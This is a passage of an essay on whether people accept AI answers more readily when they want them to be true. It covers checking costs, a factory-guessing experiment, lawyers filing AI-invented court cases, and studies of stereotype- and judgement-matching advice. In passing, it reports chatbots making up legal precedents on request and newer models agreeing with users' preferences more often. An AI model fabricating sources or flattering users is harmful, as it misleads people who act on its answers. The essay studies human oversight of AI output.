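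Finally, a clerk checks whether an AI system has copied totals correctly from hundreds of invoices. Like some participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, he has to type in the right figure whenever he rejects one, so accepting saves him work. Hutmacher and colleagues include the wish to save effort among the goals that could set off motivated reasoning. But if accepting and rejecting took the same amount of work, the clerk would lose this reason to accept, whereas the tenant would still want a yes.

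### What a study of AI advice must do

To test for wishful acceptance of AI answers, researchers could ask people with no connection to a tenant how likely it is that her lease allows early exit. They could then randomly promise half of the participants $20 if it does and the other half $20 if it doesn't. Everyone would see an answer from the same chatbot and could read the lease before judging whether it allows early exit.

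The $20 must depend on what the lease says, not on the participant's verdict. Otherwise someone might accept a yes just to earn the money, without believing it. A separate bonus for a correct verdict, the same for everyone, would mean that both groups lose the same amount if they are wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) uses a bonus of this kind, which gives participants a reason to be accurate but no reason to want a particular answer.

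After the coin toss but before the chatbot answers, the researchers should ask participants again what they expect. If the two groups' expectations already differ, hope has changed them, as Stanovich suspects it does. Hope may then affect how participants treat the answer only through those expectations, and the researchers would need to separate this from any direct effect.

Some participants should have no financial stake in the lease. Without them, a difference between the other groups could mean that people are lenient with welcome answers, strict with unwelcome ones or both. The chatbot should also make errors in both directions, so that the researchers can see whether hope makes people accept more errors or just more answers of one kind. They should record each participant's verdict separately from whether the participant opened the lease, since hope might affect either.

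Everyone uses the same chatbot, and a coin flip determines what each participant hopes for, so general trust in machines could not explain a difference between the groups. To find out whether wishful acceptance is stronger with AI than with people, the researchers would have to tell some participants that the same answers came from a human adviser.

Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because people may hardly care about $20 or a stranger's lease. Thaler's results suggest that people are more easily biased when their identity or self-image is involved. The researchers would have to ask participants how much they had hoped for a particular answer before concluding that hope made no difference.

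## How unequal checking lets welcome errors through

Hope can do harm without changing how a person weighs evidence, if it affects when she looks for it. Unequal checking means checking unwelcome answers more often or more strictly than welcome ones, so a larger share of the errors in welcome answers goes unnoticed.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose a housing adviser charges $60 to read the tenant's lease and is never wrong about what a lease allows. Acting on a wrong answer from the chatbot would cost the tenant $3,000, whether the answer was yes or no. If she left because of a mistaken yes, she would owe the $2,000 penalty and $1,000 in fees for finding a new tenant. If she stayed because of a mistaken no, when she could have left at two months' notice, she would waste three months' rent at $1,000 a month.

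By the earlier rule, a check is worth making when (1 − p) × L > c, where p is the chance that the answer is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong one and c the cost of the check. If p is 0.90, the expected loss is $300, which is more than the $60 check, so she should check. Suppose that a yes pleases her so much that she feels 99 per cent sure of it. The expected loss then seems to be only $30, so she skips the check. But the chance that the answer is right is still 0.90, so she has saved $60 by accepting an expected loss of $300.

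The two sides of the rule are equal when p is 1 − c/L, which is 0.98 here. Hope changes what she does only if it raises p above 0.98. Starting from 0.90, that takes a strong hope, because her odds would have to rise from 9 to 1 to more than 49 to 1, a factor of over five. As in the earlier example, a hope as strong as the political preferences of Thaler's participants would raise p only from 90 to about 92 per cent, where the expected loss is still $240. The same hope would matter more to someone already close to 98 per cent, because it could raise p from 97.8 to 98.2 per cent.

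Desire could also affect a person's estimate of L or c. The tenant may feel only 90 per cent sure of the yes but tell herself that her easygoing landlord would settle for $500. The expected loss then seems to be $50, and she doesn't check.

Or she may dread losing the good news. With p at 0.90, there is a one in ten chance that the adviser will tell her the answer is wrong. If she would pay D dollars to avoid that disappointment, the check seems to cost her 60 + 0.1D dollars, which is more than $300 once D exceeds $2,400. That is a lot to pay, especially since the landlord's bill would reveal the error anyway. If the AI had said no, the same feelings would make checking more attractive, because the adviser might have good news.

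Asking the tenant how sure she is would help distinguish these possibilities. If she says 90 per cent, knows the consequences of a mistake and still won't pay the adviser, her refusal does not come from hope making her overconfident.

### Counting the surviving errors

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 500 answers she wanted and 500 she didn't, and ten per cent of each group are wrong. The errors are plausible, so she checks wrong answers no more often than right ones, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. She checks 20 per cent of the wanted answers and 60 per cent of the unwanted ones, and her checks are always correct.

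| | Wanted answers | Unwanted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Errors she catches | 10 | 30 |
| Errors that survive | 40 | 20 |

She accepts 40 wrong answers that she wanted and 20 that she didn't. These errors make up about 8 per cent of the 490 wanted answers she accepts, compared with about 4 per cent of the 470 unwanted ones.

If a better model is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, eight welcome errors and four unwelcome ones survive. She is much better off, but the welcome errors still outnumber the others by two to one. This ratio, (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.6), depends on how often she checks each kind of answer, not on the model's error rate. If the better model led her to check both kinds half as often, nine welcome and seven unwelcome errors would survive. A smaller share of her mistakes would then be welcome ones, but she would make 16 mistakes instead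 of 12.

The example also assumes that wanted and unwanted answers are wrong equally often, which would not hold for a model that tends to agree with its users. *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* (UA.News) describes an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which 20 models answered old test questions. The newer models almost never invented references, but they approved of users' preferences more often than older ones did.

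These figures don't show whether hope made the user careless, because that depends on how often she would check an answer she had no feelings about. If she would check 20 per cent of those, she would have missed the 40 welcome errors anyway, and her dislike of the unwanted answers led her to catch 20 errors she would otherwise have missed. If she would check 60 per cent, she missed 20 errors because of her hopes. The card puzzles of Dawson and colleagues fit the first case better, since students reasoned better about threatening rules but no worse about flattering ones.

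Even then, her remaining mistakes would not cancel out. If she plans a move using answers about notice periods, deposits and fees, the errors she misses will mostly make the move look cheaper than it is.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that desire makes errors in AI answers harder to catch has three premises.

1. People catch plausible errors only by checking.
2. Whether people check depends on how much doubt they feel.
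3. Wanting an answer to be true lowers the doubt they feel about it.

It follows that plausible errors survive more often in welcome answers than in unwelcome ones.

A plausible answer shows no fault on reading, so it is nearly true by definition that only checking, by the reader or someone else, catches plausible errors before anyone acts on them. After that, events can also expose an error. If the tenant acts on a mistaken yes, she will learn of the mistake from her landlord's bill, whereas she may never find out about a mistaken no. In the long run, she might therefore discover more of her welcome errors than of her unwelcome ones. But the bill comes after she has lost the money, and the argument concerns errors that survive until someone acts on them.

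The link between checking and doubt is easier to dispute. People in the surveys also said they checked because a mistake would matter or would embarrass them at work. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) cites a study of service workers who didn't check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. An employee may check an answer she feels sure of, or pass on one she doubts, depending on how closely her manager looks at mistakes.

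Stakes and effort can also influence whether people check an answer, but the argument only requires doubt to be one of the influences. If two answers have the same stakes and take the same effort to check, people have more reason to check the one they doubt more. The argument doesn't apply where an employer makes people check everything, and it applies little where people never check.

Confidence may also affect what people take in once they start checking. In an experiment in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, people judged which way something was moving and then received more evidence. They took in evidence for their first judgement more readily than evidence against it, and this bias was greater when they had been more confident. The experiment did not vary desire or advice from a machine. But if hope makes the tenant more confident, she may pay less attention to the words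 about her landlord's consent even after she takes the lease out of the drawer.

The Bayesian objection to the claim that wanting an answer lowers doubt is that people may trust a welcome answer because they expected it. Hope might even increase doubt. A tenant who badly wants to move may feel that a yes is too good to be true, or she may take more care because so much depends on the answer. Extra care doesn't much weaken the claim, because the stakes are the same whether the answer is yes or no, so she would have equal reason to check both. The feeling that an answer is too good to be true is a more serious problem, because if it were common, people would check welcome answers more often than unwelcome ones.

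Welcome errors could still get through even if hope didn't reduce people's doubt. A tenant who admits that an AI's welcome answer may be wrong, but can't bear to find out, also doesn't check the lease.

### Stopping early

People are more likely to seek a second medical opinion after bad news than after good news, but a dire diagnosis is often unlikely, which could also explain the extra checking. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, therefore designed an experiment in which the welcome and unwelcome conclusions were equally likely.

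The analysis covers 84 people who played 80 rounds of a game. In each round, televisions and telephones passed along a conveyor belt, and the player had to judge whether a television factory or a telephone factory was producing them. On average, 60 per cent of a factory's output matched its name. Players could watch for as long as they liked before answering.

The researchers randomly gave each player an investment in one type of factory. Whatever they answered, players won points when they were in that type of factory and lost points when they were in the other. They also won points for correct judgements and lost points for incorrect ones. They therefore had a reason to hope for one factory, but no reason to name it unless they thought they were in it.

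Players judged 53.7 per cent of the factories to be the type they hoped for, significantly more than the share that actually were. They watched fewer items before reaching a welcome verdict than an unwelcome one, and needed a smaller share of those items to support it. They mistook 31.0 per cent of the unwelcome factories for welcome ones, but only 24.8 per cent of the welcome factories for unwelcome ones. The researchers found the same pattern with another 92 people.

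To work out how desire had this effect, they used a drift-diffusion model, which represents a decision as a point moving between two boundaries. Each boundary stands for a verdict, and the person answers when the point reaches one of them. The starting point, z, is 0.5 if the person begins halfway between the two. The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the point moves towards the correct verdict:

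v = β₀ + β₁ × evidence + β₂ × desirability.

Evidence is how strongly the items in that round favour the true factory, and desirability is 1 if the player is in the welcome factory and 0 otherwise. β₀ is a constant, β₁ is the weight of the evidence, and β₂ is the extra speed in the welcome factory. If the player's wishes have no effect, z is 0.5 and β₂ is 0.

The model fitted best when desire could affect both the starting point and the drift rate. The estimated starting point, z, was 0.512 (95 per cent interval 0.506 to 0.519), so players started very slightly closer to the welcome verdict. The estimated effect of desire on the drift rate, β₂, was 0.096 (95 per cent interval 0.082 to 0.111). Individual estimates showed a bias towards the welcome verdict in the starting point for 62 per cent of players and in the drift rate for 87 per cent.

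A head start matters less as evidence comes in, but a bias in the drift rate affects the whole process, so more evidence may not correct it. If the tenant only started out leaning towards a yes, reading the whole lease would probably lead her to the right answer. If she also gave the notice period in clause 14 more weight than the words about consent, she could read every page and still reach the wrong conclusion.

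This experiment supports the argument better than most because chance determined what each player hoped for. But Gesiarz and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome verdicts, which weakens the argument. If the two types of factory came up equally often, the error rates above imply that about 29 per cent of the welcome verdicts and 26 per cent of the unwelcome ones were wrong. In the invented count, accepted answers were twice as likely to be wrong if they were welcome. The players' hopes had a much smaller effect, although their stakes were tiny, with 100 points worth one cent.

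The players got no answers from a machine, so the experiment measured desire but not trust in machines. They also couldn't look anything up to settle the matter. Gesiarz and colleagues speculate that a pleasant false belief may have value to the person who holds it, perhaps more than the money it costs them. The tenant's dread of losing good news would be an example.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described a similar bias in his 2007 essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*. Motivated stopping is ending a search because one likes the best answer found so far. Motivated continuation is prolonging a search because one dislikes that answer. His example of motivated continuation is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that nobody had shown that smoking caused lung cancer. Fisher smoked and worked as a consultant for tobacco firms, so he may have had a motive for wanting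 more evidence.

People who keep asking until they hear the answer they want are more likely to accept it when it is wrong, even if their advisers are reliable. Suppose the tenant's lease does not let her leave early, and she can ask three advisers who are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. If she asks one, she has a 20 per cent chance of hearing a mistaken yes. If she keeps asking until somebody says yes, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. She may judge each adviser's reliability correctly and still go wrong if she stops at the first yes and disregards any noes before it.

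Yudkowsky suggests suspecting motivated stopping when someone settles on a comfortable conclusion without collecting evidence that would be quick and easy to get. The lease in the drawer is that kind of evidence. He suggests suspecting motivated continuation when someone dislikes where the evidence points and asks for more that will be slow and hard to get.

The essay presents no data, and laziness could produce the same signs. A tenant who never reads contracts would leave her lease unread whether the answer was yes or no. A person who keeps looking after an unwelcome answer may also be doing the right thing for a bad reason. A tenant who reads her lease after a no is wrong only in that she would have skipped it after a yes.

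### Invented precedents in court

Lawyers who cite cases invented by AI seem to be a test of the argument outside the laboratory. They want particular answers, they can usually look up a case before citing it, and a court may punish them if the case doesn't exist.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan described how invented cases got into a brief. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had injured his knee. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He told ChatGPT to argue that it had, then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, which ChatGPT made up.

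Schwartz looked for one of them, a decision called *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. Castel was unsure whether this happened before Schwartz wrote the brief or only before he sent excerpts from the cases to the court several weeks later. Either way, Schwartz relied on the case after failing to find it. He later described his thinking about missing cases: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get."

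Schwartz's ignorance of ChatGPT explains much of this. He had never used it before and took it for a kind of search engine. Someone who thinks a program can only find cases, never invent them, will conclude that a missing case must be somewhere else. Haste explains less, because the court had given him an extra month. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, which made checking harder, but he knew of free websites where he could look up a citation.

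Schwartz may have made excuses for the case he couldn't find, instead of asking whether it existed, because he wanted it to be real. He seems to have been asking "Can I believe this?" rather than "Must I believe this?" But a researcher with the same idea of ChatGPT and no stake in the lawsuit might have made the same excuses. The record contains no unwelcome case that Schwartz failed to find, so we can't tell whether he would have treated one differently.

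Schwartz's requests to ChatGPT are also weak evidence of wishful thinking. He asked only for support, as a wishful thinker would, but finding support is also an advocate's job. Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the brief, had read none of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him, which can explain his mistake without wishful thinking or deference to a machine.

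The lawyers stood by ChatGPT's fake cases even after Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of them and the court demanded copies. Judge Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, based on "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements, and fined them $5,000 (ABA Journal, *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*). By then, the lawyers may have wanted to avoid embarrassment more than they hoped the cases were real.

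Some of the inventions were so implausible that a careful lawyer could have become suspicious without looking anything up. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The text began with a claim over one man's death, then discussed a different man, whom an airline had refused to let board. If hope played a part, it may have affected how Schwartz read the excerpts as well as how he checked them.

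Ignorance has become a less convincing explanation since then. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a judge told a lawyer ignorance was "no longer an excuse". Some lawyers have cited invented cases again after being caught. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake and cited nonexistent cases at the end of his next sentence. In an appeal described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, opposing counsel found that six cases in the opening brief did not exist. In the reply brief, the lawyer who had cited them acknowledged a serious error but cited more nonexistent cases. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in all.

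These repeat offences also fit poorly with the central argument. A lawyer just caught citing invented cases has good reason to doubt the next one, so a lack of doubt does not easily explain why he fails to look it up. Overwork, habit or misplaced trust in another AI check may be better explanations. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a trademark lawsuit in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. The court entered a default judgment against his client, and he later had to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs.

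Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of such incidents. According to his *AI Hallucination Cases*, it generally covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, not every fake citation. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at about 712 in late December 2025. By 23 November 2026 it was 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

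The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases overall. Part of the fall may only reflect delay in finding cases. Besides the 1,390 cases from 2026, the database holds 944 from earlier years, over 200 of which were added after the end of 2025. If recent decisions are added as slowly, the latest quarterly figures are too low.

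Most of the people in these cases are not lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classes 64 of 100 British entries as involving people who represented themselves, and 18 as involving lawyers. Some entries are only suspected uses of AI. The company LawDistrict puts the share who represented themselves in American cases at 60 per cent, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

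People arguing their own case probably care more about the result than lawyers do, but they also know less law and may have no access to a legal database. Their large share of the mistakes therefore doesn't show whether desire or ignorance is the cause. Lee also warns that his figures don't show how often each group makes mistakes, because that would require knowing how many filings each group made.

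Some kinds of error are harder to catch than others. LawDistrict counted 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were invented cases, 26 per cent misleading descriptions of real cases and 20 per cent false quotations. Looking up a citation usually exposes an invented case. But someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument, and a person who hopes that it does could misread it.

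Nearly all the invented cases in the database presumably favoured whoever cited them, but this isn't strong evidence of wishful acceptance, because it would be true even if desire had no effect on checking. A lawyer has no reason to cite an invented case that hurts his client. If ChatGPT gives him one and he believes it, he may drop the argument or advise the client to settle, and the mistake will never reach the database. The database also omits every invented case that a lawyer caught before filing. It therefore can't show how often lawyers check wanted and unwanted answers, and the argument depends on those rates.

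Opposing lawyers often find the fake cases in a brief, as Avianca's lawyers did. This fits the idea that people check unwelcome claims more strictly, but opposing lawyers also have to read the cited cases to answer the brief. They would discover that a case was missing even if they did not care who won.

A federal appellate judge has advised lawyers to check a precedent especially carefully when it suits them. In a passage quoted in the UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* (2026), the judge jokingly recommends double- and triple-checking any Ninth Circuit decision that seems to vindicate the right to bear arms. The joke relies on such decisions being rare, so a lawyer should doubt one whether or not he wants it to be real.

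A fairer test would compare advocates with people who do similar research without taking a side, such as the law clerks who help judges. Both groups would use the same AI tools under similar deadlines, with the same training and access to databases, so that haste and any ignorance of the tools would affect them similarly. Researchers could count the invented cases in first drafts, before anyone else had checked them. If the advocates' drafts contained no more than the clerks', the desire for favorable answers would explain little of the advocates' failure to catch invented cases.

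## Whether people accept AI advice more when it suits them

When a lawyer files a brief full of invented cases, we can't tell how he would have treated an answer that hurt his client. Experiments can test whether people treat welcome and unwelcome answers differently, because the researchers decide what the advice says and who receives it. But few experiments on AI advice vary whether people want it to be true, and most instead vary how well it fits a stereotype or a person's own first judgement.

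### Advice that matches a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on the board of a secondary school. Three new teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores had proved 95 per cent accurate.

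The teacher with the lowest score always had a good or mixed evaluation, and one of her colleagues had the bad one. In the first experiment, with 605 people, 11.5 per cent dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when an algorithm had produced the scores, and 11.9 per cent did so when consultants had. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 per cent. Around 80 per cent dismissed the teacher with the bad evaluation, whoever had produced the scores.

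If people deferred to machines as such, participants should have followed the algorithm more often than they followed the consultants. The researchers detected no such difference, though even with both samples combined they may have missed one smaller than about five percentage points. They suggest that participants had little experience with such algorithms, unlike pilots, who routinely use reliable automation. Participants could also see the contrary evidence, as could the students in Skitka's written scenarios, who had no overall preference for the computer either.

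The second experiment also tested selective adherence. For some participants, all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames. For others, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. The third experiment repeated this with 1,345 civil servants. The table shows how many participants of Dutch descent followed the lowest score.

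| Experiment and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan-Dutch surname |
|---|---|---|
| Second, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Second, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Third, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Third, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

In the second experiment, 12.3 per cent followed the score when it counted against El Amrani, compared with 8.6 per cent when it counted against a teacher with a Dutch surname. The odds of following it were 1.5 times as high in El Amrani's case (95 per cent interval 0.95 to 2.40). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people selectively follow advice from both sources.

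The evidence for this is weak. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which considers only differences in the predicted direction. The test is legitimate because the researchers registered that prediction in advance, but the result depends on few people. Of the 383 participants who saw the name El Amrani, about 47 followed the score, compared with about 33 if they had followed it at the rate for Dutch surnames. Most of the difference came from people who thought the scores were the consultants'. Among those with the algorithm's scores, the difference was one percentage point.

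It is also unclear whether the name changed how people used the score, because El Amrani always had the lowest score. A participant who ignored the score and wanted to dismiss her because of her name would look the same as one who trusted the score more because it fitted a stereotype. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to show some participants her name with a higher score.

The civil servants did the opposite of what selective adherence predicts. They followed the lowest score less often when it counted against El Amrani (5.0 per cent) than when it counted against a teacher with a Dutch surname (8.3 per cent). They also followed the algorithm less often (4.8 per cent) than they followed the consultants (8.6 per cent).

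Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the childcare benefits scandal. Dutch tax officials had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of benefits fraud. The government resigned over it in January 2021, weeks before the civil servants took part in the study. A third of them gave the scandal as an example of public bodies using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was smaller, at 6.9 to 8.8 per cent, and could easily be due to chance.

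This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had no civil servants from before the scandal to compare with. They acknowledge that participants may also have wanted to seem unprejudiced, especially since they answered through a panel linked to the government.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also cite research on American criminal courts. Stevenson (2018) found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to accept an algorithm's low-risk score for a white defendant than a similar score for a black one. In experiments by Green and Chen (2019), lay people followed an algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. The Kentucky figures come from court records, so the judges may have known things about the defendants that the scores left out.

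None of this research varied what participants wanted to be true. The school board experiments varied the teacher's name and the source of the score, and participants had no reason to hope that El Amrani was a poor teacher. A participant could believe the stereotype and wish it were false, like the manager who expected his older colleague to struggle with new software.

### Advice that matches a first judgement

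In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations more when these matched their own professional judgement. The 124 officers in the study received advice from a mock AI system on closing off the area around a crime. Explaining the recommendations had no detectable effect on trust.

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) had mental-health professionals and psychology students judge written cases with a mock AI system. Participants were more inclined to accept a recommendation that matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI's recommendation differed from their own view.

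These results are not enough to show bias. A psychologist has to change her mind to accept advice that conflicts with her diagnosis, but not to accept advice that matches it. She may also be right to resist conflicting advice. Suppose she answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, the system does so 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The system is then right in about 97 per cent of the cases where they agree and about 31 per cent of those where they disagree. An expert should therefore accept far more of the advice that matches her own judgement, whichever answer she hopes is correct.

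Giving the two kinds of advice different amounts of thought is harder to justify. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM* (clinical reasoning and decision-making) warns clinicians against accepting AI information uncritically when it fits their intuition, and against rejecting it without due consideration when it doesn't. Acceptance rates alone can't show whether people do either of these things.

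#### When the expert and the AI make the same mistake

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied cases in which agreement is harmful because both the expert and the AI are wrong. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimate beside each image. Accurate estimates matter because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains fewer tumour cells than the pathologist thought.

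The researchers modelled the second estimate as

final estimate = constant + a × expert's first estimate + b × AI's estimate.

They did this separately for cases in which the AI's estimate was within 15 percentage points of the expert's first estimate and cases in which it was further away. In all these cases, the expert's first and final estimates were both off by more than five points.

| | Weight on own estimate (a) | Weight on AI's estimate (b) | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
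|---|---|---|---|
| AI close to first estimate | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| AI further away | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

Experts seem to have given wrong AI estimates more weight when the estimates resembled their own mistakes, and to have felt surer of the result. Rosbach and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

But the two sets of cases differed in more than closeness. The researchers included a close case only if the AI was also wrong by more than five points and the first, final and AI estimates all erred in the same direction. They did not apply these conditions to the other cases. They therefore chose the close cases partly by the final estimate, which is what they were trying to explain. When two numbers are nearly the same, their influences are also difficult to separate. A simpler measure, the share of the distance that experts moved towards the AI's estimate, differed less between the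 two sets, averaging 0.55 in close cases and 0.49 in the others.

An expert may also have a good reason to give less weight to an estimate far from her own. If she sees about 40 per cent tumour cells and the AI reports 90, the AI has probably miscounted. The AI in this study was a real model that made serious errors on some of the images.

Errors that a person and an AI share can survive without any such bias. Suppose 30 per cent of the cells are tumour cells, and the pathologist estimates 45 per cent and the AI 50. Any weighted average of the two estimates is at least 15 points too high, even if she gives the AI the same weight in every case. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rosenbacke of doctors who judged the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. Almost none of them revised a wrong decision after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the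 errors.

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to worsen confirmation bias. For half of the images, they showed experts a ten-second countdown. With the timer, experts generally moved 0.55 of the distance towards the AI's estimate, compared with 0.49 without it, but the final gap between their estimate and the AI's depended somewhat less on the initial gap. The researchers suggest that automation bias may outweigh confirmation bias when people are in a hurry, so a rushed pathologist may follow the AI whether or not it agrees with her.

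The study measured the experts' prior judgement and did not randomly assign which experts the AI agreed with. The experts had no stated reason to hope for a high or low percentage.

#### When chance determines whether the AI agrees

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, randomised whether recommendations agreed with participants' own choices. They gave 81 people eight short descriptions of patients' symptoms. For each one, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and listened to a recommendation. The researchers had written a recommendation for every diagnosis, so they could play one that confirmed or contradicted any choice. Participants then chose again and rated their confidence again.

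| | AI confirmed the first choice | AI contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Half of the recommendations came in a human-like voice and half in a machine-like one, but the type of voice made no detectable difference to any of these results.

Participants gave up their own diagnosis in nearly half of the cases where the AI contradicted it, so they did not automatically reject unwelcome advice. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see confirmation bias in the confidence ratings instead. They argue that someone equally open to confirming and contradicting evidence would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as they would gain after a confirmation.

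That doesn't follow if she can switch to another answer. Suppose she thinks diagnosis A is 60 per cent likely, and B and C 20 per cent each. The AI names the right diagnosis 70 per cent of the time and each of the wrong ones 15 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, if it names A, she should be about 88 per cent sure of A. If it names B, she should switch to B and be about 54 per cent sure. Her confidence in her chosen diagnosis rises by 28 points after a confirmation and falls by only six after a contradiction, even though she weighed both answers correctly.

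The people who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction provide better evidence of bias. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points, much less than the 0.96 that people gained after a confirmation. In the same example, someone who starts out 80 per cent sure of A, with 10 per cent each for B and C, should gain about 15 percentage points if the AI names A. She should lose about 21 if it names B, though she would still prefer A. By comparison, the participants who kept their diagnosis lost surprisingly little confidence. But they may have been those who trusted the AI least, and the researchers did not separate participants by how much they trusted it.

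Participants' slower decisions after a contradiction resemble the behaviour of people who got bad news from Ditto and Lopez's test strip. The participants may have been examining the recommendation more closely, or just needed more time because they had two diagnoses to choose between. They had nothing to look up, so the experiment did not measure whether they would check the recommendation.

It did not measure desire either, because the patients were fictional. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues point out that someone judging her own symptoms might cling to a diagnosis she hopes for or fears, or trust her sense of her body more than a general recommendation.

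#### Choosing an adviser who disagrees

People do not always seek out an adviser who agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. The researchers assumed that going to the party fit the values of participants who valued caring for others more than achievement.

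One adviser recommended going to the party because it would show that she cared. Another recommended going because it would strengthen her reputation. The third told her to stay at home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, participants chose the one who shared their values but not their decision in 40 per cent of cases, the one who shared both in 31 per cent, and the one who shared only their decision in 29 per cent.

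The preference for a dissenting adviser disappeared when participants chose an adviser for new tasks. When participants could decline the AI's help, they did so in 12 per cent of cases if it would only give advice and in 38 per cent if it would act for them.

The researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire and did not ask participants what they wanted to do. Someone who cares a great deal about her friends may still have wanted an excuse to stay at home. Choosing an adviser is also different from judging the advice. The tenant might ask a chatbot to argue that she can't leave, then dismiss its argument because she wants to move.

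### Decisions people want

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, come closer to varying desire, because they chose at random which participants got good or bad news. The participants, 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, were told that an algorithm would decide who received a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker predicted whether they would pass, submitted their worker ID and was then told that they had passed or failed.

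Workers then answered six questions about the fairness and quality of the process, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had failed rated it 1.04 points lower on average than those who had passed (95 per cent interval 0.82 to 1.26), which is about 0.7 of a standard deviation. The researchers also told some workers that the algorithm made far more mistakes about some groups than others, for example 10.7 per cent for women and 2.6 per cent for men. This lowered ratings by 0.41 points, less than half the difference between workers who failed and those who passed.

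Workers who had expected to fail also rated the algorithm higher if they passed, so agreement with their expectations does not easily explain the higher ratings. Tappin and colleagues found a similar pattern with election polls.

But Wang and colleagues asked workers what result they expected, which may differ from the result they thought they deserved. A worker may have thought herself well qualified and still expected the algorithm to misjudge her. She would then have had reason to call it unfair if she failed and to think better of it if she passed. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to also ask workers whether they thought they met the standard.

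#### Why fairness ratings say little about checking

A fairness rating records what a person thinks of how an algorithm makes decisions, not whether they think a particular answer is true. Whether a worker thinks the process is fair doesn't determine whether she checks her result for mistakes. The workers in Wang's study had no records to examine and no way to appeal, so they could not have checked their results.

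People's indifference to errors in their favour may also not carry over from decisions to answers. If the website awards a worker the qualification by mistake, she has it anyway and can start taking the better-paid tasks, so apart from honesty she has little reason to check. If a chatbot mistakenly tells the tenant that she can leave early, she will still owe the penalty if she does, so she has much more reason to look for the error.

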